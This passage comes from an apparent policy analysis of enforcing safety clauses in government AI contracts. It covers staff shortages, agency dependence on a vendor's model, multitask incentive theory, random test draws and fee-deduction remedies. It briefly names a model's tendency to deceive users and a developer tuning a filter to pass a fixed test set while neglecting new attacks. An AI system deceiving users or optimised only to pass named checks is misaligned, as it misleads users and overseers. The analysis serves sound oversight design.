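Training acquisition staff is harder when there are fewer of them. In *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), Tillipman describes an acquisition workforce "hollowed out" by retirements, buyouts and layoffs, just as the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for officials to use more discretion. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) predicts slower audits, payments and decisions by contracting officers. GAO documented substantial losses of Defense Department civilians but didn't study individual procurements, so an effect on enforcement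 is plausible but hasn't been measured.

A shortage of staff makes checkable duties more attractive, because confirming that a deadline was met takes minutes, while judging a long risk report takes days. But even quick checks need staff. Energy Department headquarters hasn't carried out its planned reviews of field office oversight since 2020, partly because it was sending its own employees to help field offices that lacked staff and expertise.

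### Dependence on the model

An agency may also depend too heavily on a model to stop using it. According to Tillipman, the Washington Post reported that military commanders relied so heavily on Anthropic's Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if the company tried to withdraw it. The military was reportedly still using Claude in operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. If an agency keeps using a model after its own leaders have called the vendor a risk, a contracting officer is unlikely to get the model switched off because the vendor delivered a log late.

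The FDIC had a more ordinary version of this problem. It didn't use the option periods in its IT contract, but its board approved a temporary extension of the contract while the agency prepared a new one.

The fictional agency can make a suspension less disruptive by having the laboratory test a second company's model in advance, so that staff could switch to it for a few weeks. This costs money, and the second model might be worse, but without a substitute the program office will probably ask the contracting officer to be lenient every time.

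### What the tests leave out

Even reliable enforcement could lead contractors to neglect safety work that can't be checked. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied people who divide their effort among several tasks when an employer can measure only some of them. If the employer rewards the measured tasks, people may neglect the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

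Suppose the developer's safety team has ten weeks before a release. It can tune the filter against attacks like those in Test Set B, or it can look for kinds of attack that nobody has tried yet. Protection requires both, so let it equal the product of the weeks spent on each. If the team splits its time evenly, protection is 5 × 5 = 25. If the contract rewards only the test result and the team spends nine weeks on tuning, the test score rises but protection falls to 9 × 1 = 9.

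Leaving aside the risk that a noisy test imposes on the developer, Holmström and Milgrom's result for the best reward per unit of measured work comes down to

best reward = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *k* × *B*<sub>2</sub>

*B*<sub>1</sub> is the value of another week of measured work, *B*<sub>2</sub> is the value of another week of unmeasured work, and *k* is the number of unmeasured weeks that each extra measured week displaces. With an even split, another week of either is worth 5. If each week of tuning displaces a full week of unmeasured work, the best reward is 5 − 1 × 5 = 0, so the agency should not reward the test result. If it displaces only 0.4 of a week, the best reward is 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3. Sometimes *k* is negative because measured work makes unmeasured work easier. For example, good session logs can help engineers notice a new kind of attack.

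A developer that must pass named tests has a reason to prioritize those tests over risks the contract doesn't measure, such as new attack methods or a model's tendency to deceive its users. Karnofsky suspects that Anthropic neglected ordinary security work, which would fit this pattern.

People can also change what gets counted. GAO cites a 2024 review that found four Energy Department contractors had recorded hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements or suggestions. Another review found that managers at Los Alamos pressed staff to rate problems as minor.

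The fictional clause uses pass marks, which limits the distortion somewhat. Once the filter blocks 95% of Test Set B, the developer earns nothing more by reaching 99%, so its engineers can go back to other work. The distortion is strongest when the developer is just short of the mark and a deadline is close.

Among other replies, supporters of checkable duties propose combining the fixed tests with a risk report. The report gives the developer a reason to look beyond the tests, though a weaker one.

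Random checks also help. Suppose the laboratory keeps ten families of attack in reserve and draws two of them every six months. If the developer has neglected three of the ten, the chance that a draw includes at least one of those is

1 − (7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 53%

Over two draws, it is about 78%. The developer can't tell which families it could safely ignore, so it has to prepare for all ten, but it has no extra reason to prepare for an eleventh that the laboratory hasn't thought of.

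To cover what checkable terms leave out, the contract needs a general duty to take any further step that a reasonable provider would take. An agency would rarely enforce this duty, but under it a developer that knew about a serious new attack and ignored it could not defend itself by pointing to a good score on the contract's test set.

### Remedies for the fictional clause

The agency should match each remedy to the failure and decide on the match before award:

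| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Late or defective monthly log | Rejection and a small deduction from the fee |
| Filter below 95% after 30 days | Suspension of the function, with no charge for it |
| Function left on during a suspension | Agency blocks its own users the same day and sends a cure notice; termination if the developer still doesn't comply |
| Repeated failures during the year | No option year |
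| Record that appears to be false | Referral to the agency's inspector general, with a possible False Claims Act case |

Suspension is already in the clause. The deduction and a more informative invoice require two new paragraphs:

> 18. If the contracting officer has not received an acceptable record by its due date, the monthly fee falls by 2% for each full week of delay, up to 12%. The developer subtracts this amount from its next invoice. If the developer does not, the agency's payment office subtracts it.
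>
> 19. On each invoice, the developer states that every safeguard this clause requires at that time is in place, or lists those that are not. The developer charges nothing for the function while a suspension applies.

If the fee is $400,000 a month, a log that arrives three weeks late costs the developer $24,000. The agency must be able to defend the rate, because a board may refuse to enforce a deduction that is a penalty rather than a reasonable forecast of the agency's loss. It could show, for example, that having its own engineers review the sessions would cost about $8,000 a week.

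Paragraph 18 also avoids the FDIC's mistake. To apply the deduction, the payment office needs only the due date and the date the contracting officer received an acceptable record, so the developer can't escape it by reporting nothing.

An agency is more likely to make a deduction like this than to terminate the contract, because a deduction doesn't require it to find another model, persuade the program office or prepare for a lawsuit. For the developer, a certain loss of $24,000 equals the expected loss from a 1-in-200 chance of losing the whole $4.8 million annual fee, and the actual chance that an agency would terminate over a late log may be lower. The deduction would also help in a later fraud case, because the agency would have reduced its payment over the failure instead of knowingly paying in full.

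The developer might treat the deduction as the price of skipping the work. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that more parents came late after Israeli day-care centers introduced a small fine for collecting children late. The fictional developer might likewise decide that losing 2% a week is cheaper than paying reviewers. Accepting the deduction should therefore never entitle the developer to keep the function on, and the contracting officer should send a cure notice when the deduction reaches 12%, after six weeks.
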